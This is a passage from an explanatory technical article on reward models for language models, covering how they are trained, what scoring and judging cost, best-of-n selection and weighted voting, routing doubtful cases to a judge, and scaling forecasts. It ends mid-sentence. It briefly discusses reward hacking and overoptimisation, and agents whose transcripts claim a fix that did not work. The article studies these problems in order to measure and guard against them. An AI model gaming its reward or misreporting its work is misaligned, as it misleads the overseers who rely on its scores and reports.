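# Cost, accuracy and overoptimisation of reward models at scale

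## What a reward model is and how it is used to judge answers

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of another AI model in place of a person. Developers use one because human judgement is slow and expensive, and because many of the qualities they want in an answer, such as helpfulness or tact, have no test that a computer can run. They collect a limited number of human judgements, train the network to predict them, and then use it to score all later answers. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which gradually adjusts a language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers call the model that writes the answers the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, even when they use the scores only to choose among its answers and not to train it.

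Most of the judgements are preference comparisons, in which a judge chooses the better of two answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that people often find comparing easier than grading, and do it more reliably. Labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, as Nathan Lambert describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Website users and language models can also act as judges. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drew about 15 million pairs from users' votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had one of its earlier language models judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs on which the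 verdict was clear.

### From language model to scorer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, that summarises the text so far. Its final layer converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a scalar reward model, developers replace that layer with a linear layer that outputs one number, a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state. This number is the score $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, which the model reads together in a single pass without generating any text. The rest of the network starts from the language model's weights, so it starts with what that model had already learned. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that such models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters (adjustable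 weights).

A comparison contains no scores, so training needs an assumption that links the two. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into a function of the difference between two scores:

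$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written $\sigma$. Suppose one answer scores 2.0 and another 1.0. The gap is 1.0, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge would prefer the first answer 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3.0 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is

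$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge preferred the first answer and 1.31 if the judge preferred the second. A model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, which is the level of chance. Training on a pair hardly changes the weights if the model already orders it correctly by a wide margin, but changes them considerably if the model orders it wrongly. This procedure is logistic regression on score differences.

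Researchers usually report a reward model's accuracy rather than its loss. Accuracy is the share of comparisons kept out of training in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. It doesn't measure the size of the gap, so a preferred answer that leads by 0.01 counts as much as one that leads by 3.0, though the two gaps have very different effects on a policy trained on those scores.

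A score of 2.0 means nothing by itself because the formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change the predicted preferences or the loss. Neither would adding a different constant for each prompt, since each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. The training loss therefore does not guarantee that a 2.0 on a cookery question and a 2.0 on a legal question indicate equal quality, so applying one cut-off to answers to different prompts may not hold them to the same standard.

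The Bradley–Terry model also makes a crude assumption about judges, that their preferences among answers to a prompt fit on a single scale. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, even if real judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the model as a local approximation to a more complex feedback process. The resulting score is therefore a proxy, fitted to whatever the judges responded to in the answers they saw.

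### Verdicts written as text

A generative reward model keeps the language model's output layer and gives its verdict in words. In the simplest version, the model gives this verdict without reasoning first. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, showed a model a maths problem and a proposed solution, asked whether the answer was correct, and trained it to reply "Yes" or "No". The probability of "Yes" was the score. In a second version, the model wrote a step-by-step check before replying. Two checks of the same solution can end in opposite verdicts, so the team averaged the probability over 32 checks.

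One example shows how writing out its reasoning can help a reward model catch a mistake. In a word problem, two streaming services cost 10 dollars a month each, with 20% off for taking both, and the proposed solution charges 8 dollars for the pair instead of 16. A scalar model, trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect so that its score was the probability of a correct solution, gave this one 0.999. The reasoning model gave it 0.0015. The gap was smaller for a wrong answer to a harder algebra problem, which the scalar model scored at 0.827 and the reasoning model at 0.438, only just below one half.

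Developers can also prompt an off-the-shelf language model to judge answers, without further training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists this practice, "LLM-as-a-judge", as the most common kind of generative reward model. A typical prompt presents two answers, instructs the model to disregard their order and length, and asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict for one answer or a tie. Hybrid models write a critique and then output a number. Some papers call scalar models "discriminative". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, criticises them for leaving a language model's ability to generate text largely unused.

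Whether that ability improves judging depends on how the model is used. Lambert's textbook reports that generative models tended to score lower than scalar ones on tests built for reward models. More recently, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained one of each type from the same 3-billion-parameter language model on the same preference data, and the generative one ranked answers significantly better. Most of that advantage disappeared when the two models supplied the reward in reinforcement learning. The team argues that a generative model learns to pick the better answer, while reinforcement learning also requires a measure of how much better it is. They add that the probability of the final verdict is a poor measure of this, especially after written reasoning. Basing each answer's reward on the number of rival answers it beat worked better.

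Even so, developers are moving towards reward models that write out their judgements. DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models from the training of its 2026 flagship. For tasks with no simple check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a generative reward model in which the policy itself judges answers against written criteria. Writing out the reasoning takes more compute per judgement, often many times more.

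### Ranking, selecting and training

The lowest-risk use of a reward model is to sort existing outputs. A developer scores answers, discards the worst, and either keeps the rest as training data or shows them to a user in order of score. Each scoring error lets through one bad answer or discards one good one.

In best-of-n selection, the policy generates $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, and the choice depends only on which answer scores highest, not on the gaps between scores.

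Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the policy itself. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.0 yield signals of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Subtracting the average also removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores. The cycle then repeats with new answers from the updated policy, often for hundreds or thousands of steps.

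Most such training includes a penalty on the policy's distance from its starting point, in the form of the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \text{average over the new policy's answers of } \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a policy writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Zero nats means the policy has not changed, and at 6 nats the new policy's answers are, on geometric average, about 400 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one.

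Best-of-n also has a KL divergence from the original policy, because always returning the top answer amounts to a different policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 0.6 nats for 4 samples, 1.8 for 16, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples takes sixty times as much sampling and adds about four nats, so in practice the compute required keeps best-of-n close to the original policy.

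Reinforcement learning has no such limit, which is much of the reason it tests a reward model most severely. When a system filters or picks among answers from an unchanged policy, a flaw in the reward model matters only if an answer that exploits it happens to turn up, whereas training makes such answers more likely. Suppose the reward model overrates length because longer answers really were better in its training comparisons. The policy then writes longer answers, the next round starts from those, and the reward model is soon scoring text unlike anything in its training data, where its scores have the least support. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores, which a reward model can get wrong even if it orders every pair correctly. Gao and colleagues found that quality both rose and fell more slowly per nat under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, but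 reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point.

A reward model can greatly overstate how much an agent has improved in training, and the size of the error depends on which reward model is used. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents that operate computer programs, and judged every training attempt with both a reward model and the rule-based check of OSWorld, a benchmark for such agents. With a reward model named CUAJudge, the pass rate according to the reward model rose 25.0 percentage points more than the rule-based pass rate within 75 training steps. Under the same training, the excess was 4.2 points for the paper's own reward model and 2.9 for a third, OS-Themis.

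To guard against this when training R1, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage. More steps might have led to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the scorer's flaws instead of improving. For maths and code, DeepSeek used rules and test cases instead of a neural reward model. High benchmark accuracy would not have made these precautions unnecessary. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on their benchmark tracked best-of-n results closely but was not sufficient for success in reinforcement learning.

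### Goodhart's law and scaling laws

Reward models are subject to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Here the measure is the proxy reward, the score used to train the policy or to select answers in best-of-n sampling. It stands in for the true quality of the answers, which is expensive to measure because people have to judge it. Experimenters therefore often replace the human judges with a larger, fixed reward model, whose score is called the gold reward. Overoptimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward, or true quality, falls. Both typically rise together at first, so some optimisation helps, and the practical difficulty is knowing when to stop.

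Forecasts of when to stop, and of how good a reward model will be, take the form of scaling laws: fitted formulas that relate performance to a quantity such as model size, amount of data or amount of optimisation. The most familiar shape is the power law,

$$L = a\,N^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ is, say, the number of parameters, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researcher fits to measurements. Every tenfold increase in $N$ multiplies the loss by the same factor. With $b = 0.1$ that factor is 0.79, so a loss of 0.60 at one billion parameters would become 0.48 at ten billion and 0.38 at a hundred billion. The relative gain stays constant while the absolute gain shrinks and the bill grows tenfold each time. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line, and a forecaster extends the line past the last measured point.

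Kaplan and colleagues made such laws famous in 2020 by showing that a language model's loss follows a power law in model size, data and computing power. *WorldPM* studied reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found power laws on some kinds of test but no trend on others.

Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue. A close fit to existing data is weak evidence for that, since a flexible enough formula will fit almost anything. A correct prediction made before the measurement is much better evidence. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n, which is not a power law, when they had data only up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment to 60,000 samples, extending the range from about 6 nats to about 10, and the formula held.

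Anyone planning to use a reward model has to work out how much scoring will cost at the volume they need, how accurate a model of a given size and training set will be, and how far they can optimise a policy against its scores before the quality of the policy's answers drops. These questions have to be considered together, because a larger reward model generally withstands more optimisation but costs more per answer scored.

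## Estimating the cost of scoring and choosing between a fast scorer and a reasoning judge

A scalar reward model costs little to run because the text it scores already exists. A policy writes an answer one token at a time, and each token requires a separate run of the whole network, called a forward pass, because it depends on the tokens before it. The reward model has all the tokens from the start, so it can process them in parallel in a single forward pass. It can also score hundreds of answers in one batch, since they don't depend on one another, and it can be much smaller than the policy.

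A reasoning judge, which is a generative reward model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, gives up most of these savings for verdicts that may be better. It is worth using only if it improves results more than spending the same money another way. The best alternative is often to use a cheap scorer and sample more answers from the policy.

### The arithmetic of a score

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. For a scorer with 8 billion parameters and a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, that comes to

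$$2 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (10^{6}\times 10^{3}) = 1.6\times10^{19}\ \text{operations}$$

An H100, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia, scores text at roughly $2.5\times10^{14}$ operations per second, judging by the timings discussed below. One H100 would score the million answers in about 18 hours. At a rental price of $4 an hour, the job costs around $70, or $0.00007 an answer. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) gives a cost of $0.00013 per sample on A100s, the previous generation of processor. Including a 500-token prompt with each answer raises the cost by half, unless the software processes a shared prompt once and reuses the result.

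The two-operation rule leaves out attention, the step in which the network compares each token with all earlier ones. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) includes a term for attention that grows with the square of the text's length. For a typical model of this size, with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, this term adds about 2% for a 1,000-token answer but doubles the total computation at 49,000 tokens. The simple rule is therefore accurate enough for chat answers, but its estimates are far too low for the transcripts of long agent runs.

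Writing a rationale takes the same two operations per parameter per token as scoring existing text, but far more time. To produce each token, the processor must fetch every weight from memory. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes, and an H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so each token takes about 5 milliseconds and a 1,000-token rationale about 5 seconds. Scoring 1,000 existing tokens takes about 0.06 seconds, because the processor can fetch the weights once and use them for all the tokens. Batching narrows the gap, since each fetch can be used to add a token to many rationales. But every unfinished rationale needs its own key–value cache, a store of intermediate results for the tokens so far. These caches fill the memory and the processor has to read them again at every step, which limits the size of the batch. Commercial prices reflect the difference.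 In 2024 OpenAI charged four times as much for a GPT-4o output token as for an input token.

### The price of a human label

Human judgement costs hundreds or thousands of times as much as a score. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated the cost of a human label at $0.67, against $0.06 for a label from GPT-4. The human estimate applies Google Cloud's annotation price of $0.11 per 50 words to a 304-word comparison of summaries, and leaves out annotator training and the higher pay of experts. Human labels for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of scalar reward models, cost between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair of answers. Scoring both answers in a pair costs less than $0.0003, even at the higher of the two estimates above.

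Simple tasks also cost less when people do them. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers labelled short TikTok comments for hate speech at $0.083 each, while GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 of the comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Human labels can cost more than their advertised price. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples but kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable labels cost $93.33. According to the same paper, AI companies sell their services at a loss, in which case a model's label costs more to produce than its price suggests.

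A reward model still needs labels for its training, so the developer pays mostly at the start rather than for every answer.

### A small scorer and a large judge on the same problems

Montgomery and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward model on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition. The policy was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer with the Bradley–Terry loss on correct and incorrect solutions to about 11,400 maths problems. The judge, Heimdall, had 32 billion parameters and wrote a long check of each solution. The table gives the average number of operations and the average time on a single H100 for 32 solutions to one problem. The last column gives operations per second.

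| Step | Model size | Operations | Seconds | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 32 solutions | 32 billion | $2.0\times10^{16}$ | 1,434 | $1.4\times10^{13}$ |
| Scoring each solution | 1.5 billion | $4.1\times10^{14}$ | 1.66 | $2.5\times10^{14}$ |
| Judging each solution twice | 32 billion | $6.2\times10^{16}$ | 3,424 | $1.8\times10^{13}$ |

Scoring the solutions adds 2% to the operations used to write them and 0.1% to the time. Having the judge check each solution once takes $3.1\times10^{16}$ operations, which is 76 times as many as scoring and more than the policy used to write the solutions. The processor also performed about 14 times as many operations per second when scoring as when judging, even though the team used software that batches text generation efficiently.

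Most of the 76-fold gap comes from model size, because the judge was about 21 times the size of the scorer. Writing rationales accounts for the remaining factor of three or four. A scalar scorer with 32 billion parameters would have needed around $9\times10^{15}$ operations, close to half as many as writing the solutions took, though it would still have finished in well under a minute. Scoring therefore adds few operations relative to writing the solutions only if the scorer is much smaller than the policy. The team tested neither a 32-billion-parameter scorer nor a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, so the experiment can't separate the effect of format on accuracy from the effect of size.

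### Using scores to weight a vote

Cheap scores are useful only if they improve the final choice. In this experiment, the obvious way of using them, picking the highest-scoring solution, did worse than majority voting, which needs no reward model. Majority voting, which papers often call self-consistency, samples many solutions to a maths problem and returns the most common final answer. On AIME 2025, it was right 66.6% of the time with 32 solutions, compared with 60.8% for best-of-32 with the scorer.

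Best-of-n relies on the single highest score, so it can fail if the scorer overrates just one wrong solution among 32. The chance of sampling such a solution grows with every extra sample, which is an early form of overoptimisation. Voting fails when the policy makes the same mistake often enough. Weighted voting combines the two methods by adding the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and returning the answer with the largest total.

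Suppose five of ten solutions reach the answer 12 with an average score of 0.3, four reach 15 with an average of 0.6, and one reaches 20 with a score of 0.9. Majority voting returns 12 and best-of-10 returns 20. The weighted totals are 1.5, 2.4 and 0.9, so weighted voting returns 15. A second method, pessimistic verification, takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty for thin support:

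$$\text{average score} - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a+1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of solutions, $n_a$ is the number that reach answer $a$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The team used $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives 0.11, 0.37 and 0.32 in the example, and the method also returns 15.

| Accuracy with 32 solutions (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
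| One solution, no selection | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Both hybrids beat majority voting on all four benchmarks, but the margins are small. A gain of 2.5 points on AIME 2025 is less than one problem in 30. The paper's error bars, about half a point, come from redrawing solutions to the same problems, so they don't account for variation in which problems the competition set. The consistency of the gains across benchmarks is better evidence, especially since it includes science questions unlike the scorer's training data.

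Bradley–Terry scores include an arbitrary additive constant, which can distort weighted voting. If the constant is large, every solution gets nearly the same weight and the result is close to majority voting. Negative scores are worse, because each additional solution that reaches an answer lowers that answer's total. Anyone using raw scores as weights should first map them to a range such as 0 to 1. Montgomery and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that keeps the scores centred on zero.

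With two checks per solution, its best setting, the judge overtook the hybrids beyond about $2.2\times10^{16}$ operations or 22.5 minutes per problem. With one check per solution, it never caught up for any number of solutions up to 128. Below the two-check threshold, the compute used for checking would have helped more if it had gone to generating more solutions, since no judge can pick a correct solution that the policy hasn't written, but above the threshold more solutions add little.

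The largest lead the paper reports for the hybrids, 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes, exaggerates their advantage. According to the paper's timings, 13.8 minutes is just enough to write one solution and check it twice, so the judge had only one solution to choose from, while the scorer had 16. At 15.7 minutes, when the judge had four, the lead was 2.8 points.

### Returns to spending more on each judgement

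Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, had already shown how a comparison that ignores the cost of judging can mislead. They used the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, to solve competition problems and, after further training, to check the solutions. With 32 checks per solution, the judge matched majority voting while using a quarter as many solutions, which looks like a saving. But each check was up to twice as long as a solution. If $S$ is the number of solutions, $V$ the number of checks on each and $\lambda$ the length of a check relative to a solution, the total cost is proportional to

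$$C = S(1+\lambda V)$$

If each check uses twice as much compute as generating a solution ($\lambda = 2$) and each solution is checked 32 times ($V = 32$), a checked solution uses as much compute as 65 unchecked ones. The judge needed 8 times as much compute as majority voting to match its accuracy, and 128 times as much to gain 3.8%.

The trade-off was better with a stronger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, which needed 4 times the compute to match majority voting on AIME 2025 and 16 times to gain 2.5%. A trained judge reached the same accuracy as an untrained one with up to 16 times less compute. The benefit was concentrated in hard problems, where the relative improvement reached 30%. Majority voting stops improving at around 128 solutions, so a judge that uses much more compute may still be worth having for problems that voting can't solve however many solutions are sampled.

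The team also fitted scaling laws for dividing a budget $C$ between solutions and checks. The best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$, so a hundredfold increase in budget means about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many checks on each. The exponents come from one model on 128 problems. The tendency to favour solutions over checks also appeared with other models, so it is safer to rely on than the exact values.

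Repeated checking has diminishing returns for a statistical reason. A scalar model gives the same text the same score every time, whereas a judge's sampled verdicts vary, and averaging them cancels some of the error. If the judge's systematic error is $b$ and its verdicts scatter around that with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $k$ independent verdicts has

$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

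Collecting more verdicts reduces the variance but not the bias. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that when judges ranked solutions, variance fell steadily as they used more compute, but a residual bias remained. In the same study, comparing randomly chosen pairs of solutions gave better rankings than a tournament with the same compute, because variance fell more slowly when the judge compared similar candidates.

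DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge, shows the same flattening on general questions. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it to write its own criteria for each prompt, criticise the answers by those criteria, and mark each answer from 1 to 10. When they sampled the judge repeatedly, they added up the marks. They also trained a meta reward model, a scalar scorer that predicts whether a critique has reached the right verdict, and counted only the half of the critiques that it rated highest. Their baseline was a scalar reward model trained from the same language model on compatible data.

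| Reward model | Verdicts per judgement | Average accuracy on four benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar baseline | 1 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, most likely wording | 1 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, sampled | 1 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, sampled | 8 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, sampled | 32 | 71.0 |
| With meta reward model | 8 | 72.0 |
| With meta reward model | 32 | 72.8 |

Increasing the number of sampled verdicts from one to eight added 2.7 points, and increasing it to 32 added another 0.4. Most of the first gain only made up for the accuracy that a single verdict loses through sampling. Compared with one verdict produced by always choosing the most likely next token, eight samples gained only 0.7 points. The meta reward model, a fast scorer that checks the judge's critiques, improved accuracy with less compute than sampling more verdicts. With eight verdicts it beat plain voting with 32, and it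 adds only one scoring pass per critique.

Liu and colleagues also report that 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge matched a single verdict from a 671-billion-parameter version, and they present this as a case for taking more samples instead of using a larger model. The smaller judge mainly saves memory, though. The larger model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so one verdict from it takes far fewer operations than 32 from the smaller judge.

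The gains from longer reasoning are also limited. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests judges of long videos, turning on reasoning raised a Gemini model's accuracy from 51.7% to 59.5%, but moving from a low to a high reasoning budget added only half a percentage point. Turning on reasoning raised the cost by only about 10%, because each judgement already involved 84,000 tokens of input.

The type of task matters more than the amount of reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters as judges with reasoning switched on and off, which kept model size constant, unlike the Heimdall comparison. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. On safety and factual knowledge, the gains were small and sometimes negative, partly because reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations.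 Much stronger judges showed a similar pattern. The best 8-billion-parameter scorer in *Skywork-Reward-V2* averaged 88.6% on seven benchmarks, against 86.0% for a combined vote of the large language models that had helped to label its training data. The large models were ahead on the two benchmarks that test objective correctness, by 2.4 and 4.4 points, and behind on the other five.

DeepSeek-GRM is an exception to this rule. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark with checkable answers, the scalar baseline scored 66.7% and the judge scored 60.4% with 32 verdicts. A judge's reasoning helps with checkable tasks only if the judge can do the checking, and this one started from a 2024 language model that was not built for long reasoning.

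### Judges that run tools

More reasoning can't supply evidence that the judge doesn't have, so several verifiers from 2026 run code or inspect files before giving a verdict. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check a maths solution twice, once forwards from the premises and once backwards from the answer, and to run Python when it needs a calculation. When the model chose among 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems, its choice was correct 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reasoning judge of the same size without tools or special training.

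The paper's headline 25-point lead is over an 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model, and maths made up only 7.5% of the Skywork data. A fairer comparison is with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which specialises in maths and scores each step of a solution. It reached 70.2% on MATH500 and beat the tool-using verifier by 95.4% to 93.3% on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. The tool-using verifier averaged 8,349 tokens and 323 seconds per verification, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the base model. The extra tokens and time look reasonable for hard problems but wasteful for easy ones.

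Tools matter more when an agent's work leaves something behind to inspect. An agent's transcript may make a convincing case that it fixed a program when the program still fails. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. They had five recorded runs of each task, and 36 tasks had both passing and failing runs. Their verifier works out the requirements from the task description without seeing the agent's account, runs checks in a reconstruction of the finished environment, and passes a run only if it can establish that the run succeeded. It picked a successful run in 30 of the 36 tasks, compared with 24 for a method that used the same language model to score the transcripts.

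That lead is smaller against transcript scoring with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which reached about 28. The test also favoured the verifier by giving it credit if any of the top-ranked runs succeeded. The verifier sorts runs into only a few grades, which produces ties, and a user who has to pick one run from a tie would sometimes pick a failure.

Repeated checks may also help more when the judge has tools. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), a majority vote over repeated checks improved a verifier for graphical-interface agents more than it improved rival methods. The paper attributes this to the range of tools the verifier can use, which fits the formula above because checks that gather different evidence share less of their error.

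Predicting the result of a test can sometimes replace running it. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter reward model that generates a predicted test report for a proposed software fix. Using it to choose among eight runs raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 55.0% to 68.2%. An older verifier of the same size reached 59.6%, so the extra accuracy came from better training and a more useful output format.

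### Sending only doubtful cases to the judge

An operator can use different reward models for different answers. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined an 8-billion-parameter scorer with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, as the judge. The scorer read both answers in a pair and output the difference in quality and a measure of how far the pair was from its training data. If that distance exceeded a threshold, the pair went to the judge.

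The measure deliberately ignores doubt that arises when two answers are about equally good. The scorer's predicted difference is then near zero, but a judge can't help much because people would disagree too. On text that is unfamiliar to the scorer, a judge may well do better because it is a stronger model.

On the benchmark RewardBench, the scorer alone was right 87.3% of the time and the judge 92.3%. Sending 42.5% of pairs to the judge gave 91.6% accuracy, most of the possible gain, and cut the running time from 1,113 seconds to 609. Sending the same number of pairs at random gave only 89.1%. Unfamiliar pairs took the judge longer, but the method was still more accurate than random selection at equal running times, reaching 90.6% in about 540 seconds with fewer pairs.

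RM-Bench, which includes wrong answers written in an attractive style, was harder. The scorer alone reached 68.0% accuracy and the judge alone 88.1%, while sending 44.1% of pairs to the judge gave 81.9%. A weaker scorer makes a larger share of its errors on pairs that resemble its training data, and routing can't catch those errors.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* similarly uses a router to decide, for each comparison, whether a judge should reason. It maximises accuracy subject to a limit on average cost. A router tuned on one mix of tasks can exceed that limit on another, so the method optimises for the worst mix within a set KL divergence of the training data. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) checks selectively within a single run of a coding agent. A small trained verifier scores proposed actions, and the scores also determine which steps get a fuller comparison.

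### Working out which to use

A scorer's low price per answer comes on top of a fixed cost for labels and training, while an off-the-shelf judge has almost no fixed cost. If $F$ is the scorer's fixed cost, and $c_{\text{scorer}}$ and $c_{\text{judge}}$ are the costs per answer, the scorer becomes cheaper overall after

$$n = \frac{F}{c_{\text{judge}}-c_{\text{scorer}}}$$

answers. Labels dominate $F$. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, three times as many as scoring. For an 8-billion-parameter scorer and 290,000 pairs of 1,000-token answers, one pass through the data comes to $2.8\times10^{19}$ operations, or about 31 hours on a single H100. That costs less than $150, although failed runs and experiments multiply it.

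In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 carefully filtered pairs overtook the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The paper prices labels at $0.50 for a human judgement, $0.05 for a language model's judgement guided by human examples, and $0.01 for automatic filtering of existing pairs. Its worked example for a $50,000 budget doesn't quite add up, because 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided ones leave no money for filtering. Cutting the guided labels to 300,000 frees $10,000, enough to filter a million pairs. Time may be a tighter limit than money, since the project's annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week and would need around five months to produce 50,000.

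With $F$ at $50,000 and a judge that costs one cent per answer, the scorer pays for itself after about 5 million answers. If the judge costs a tenth of a cent, the figure is nearly 60 million. A reinforcement learning run with 1,000 steps and 4,000 answers per step needs 4 million scores, so a single run might not justify training a scorer from scratch on cost alone, though its speed might. A suitable published scorer removes most of $F$ and usually settles the matter. Otherwise, the choice can proceed in this order:

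1. Look for a rule or a test that decides the question directly, such as a known final answer or a program's test suite. Where one exists, it is usually cheaper and harder to fool than either kind of reward model.

2. Collect about 400 human comparisons of answers from the policy that the reward model will judge, and run the candidate scorer and judge on them. At an accuracy of 80%, a sample of that size has a standard error of 2 points. Split the results by type of task, because a judge that is well ahead on maths may be no better on tone or safety. Small subsets will detect only large differences.

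3. Compare complete systems at the same total cost, including the cost of writing the answers. If answers have a final result that a program can match, test the scorer with weighted voting against the judge with fewer answers. Open-ended writing offers nothing to count votes on, which makes the accuracy of each individual judgement more important.

4. If the judge wins only on some cases, send it those cases. Begin with one verdict per case and add more only while accuracy on the labelled sample keeps rising. For a reward model that will train a policy, repeat the measurement as the policy changes, and treat the judge's value as a training signal as a separate question from its accuracy.

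5. For agents, price the transcript before anything else. Reading 100,000 tokens takes an 8-billion-parameter scorer about $5\times10^{15}$ operations once attention is included, some 300 times as many as a 1,000-token answer. That is about 20 seconds on an H100, or two cents. At that length a short rationale adds little to the cost of reading, so the scorer loses much of its price advantage over a judge of the same size. If the finished work is still available, compare both with a verifier that runs checks on it, and include the cost of rebuilding the environment for every candidate.

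## Forecasting a reward model's accuracy from its size and training data

A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger reward model or more preference data can train several small reward models and extrapolate. The arithmetic is the same as for a language model's scaling law, but the forecast is less dependable because a reward model's accuracy also depends heavily on its labels, the language model it starts from and the kind of test. A curve fitted to size alone stops applying when any of those changes.

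### Fitting a curve and testing it

Bradley–Terry loss on held-out comparisons is usually easier to forecast than accuracy because it reflects the size of the gaps between scores. With 2,000 test pairs and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error of accuracy is about one point, which can be as large as the gain from using a larger model. However, loss also depends on the scale of the scores, so it can rise when a model orders more pairs correctly but becomes overconfident. Multiplying all of a model's scores by one constant, chosen to minimise the loss on separate comparisons, corrects for this without changing the accuracy.

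The developer then trains a ladder of models, for example four sizes on each of four amounts of data. All of them should start from the same family of language models and use the same mixture of data and the same test. Each size may need its own learning rate, since a badly tuned large model would make the trend look weaker than it is. A common formula for the results is

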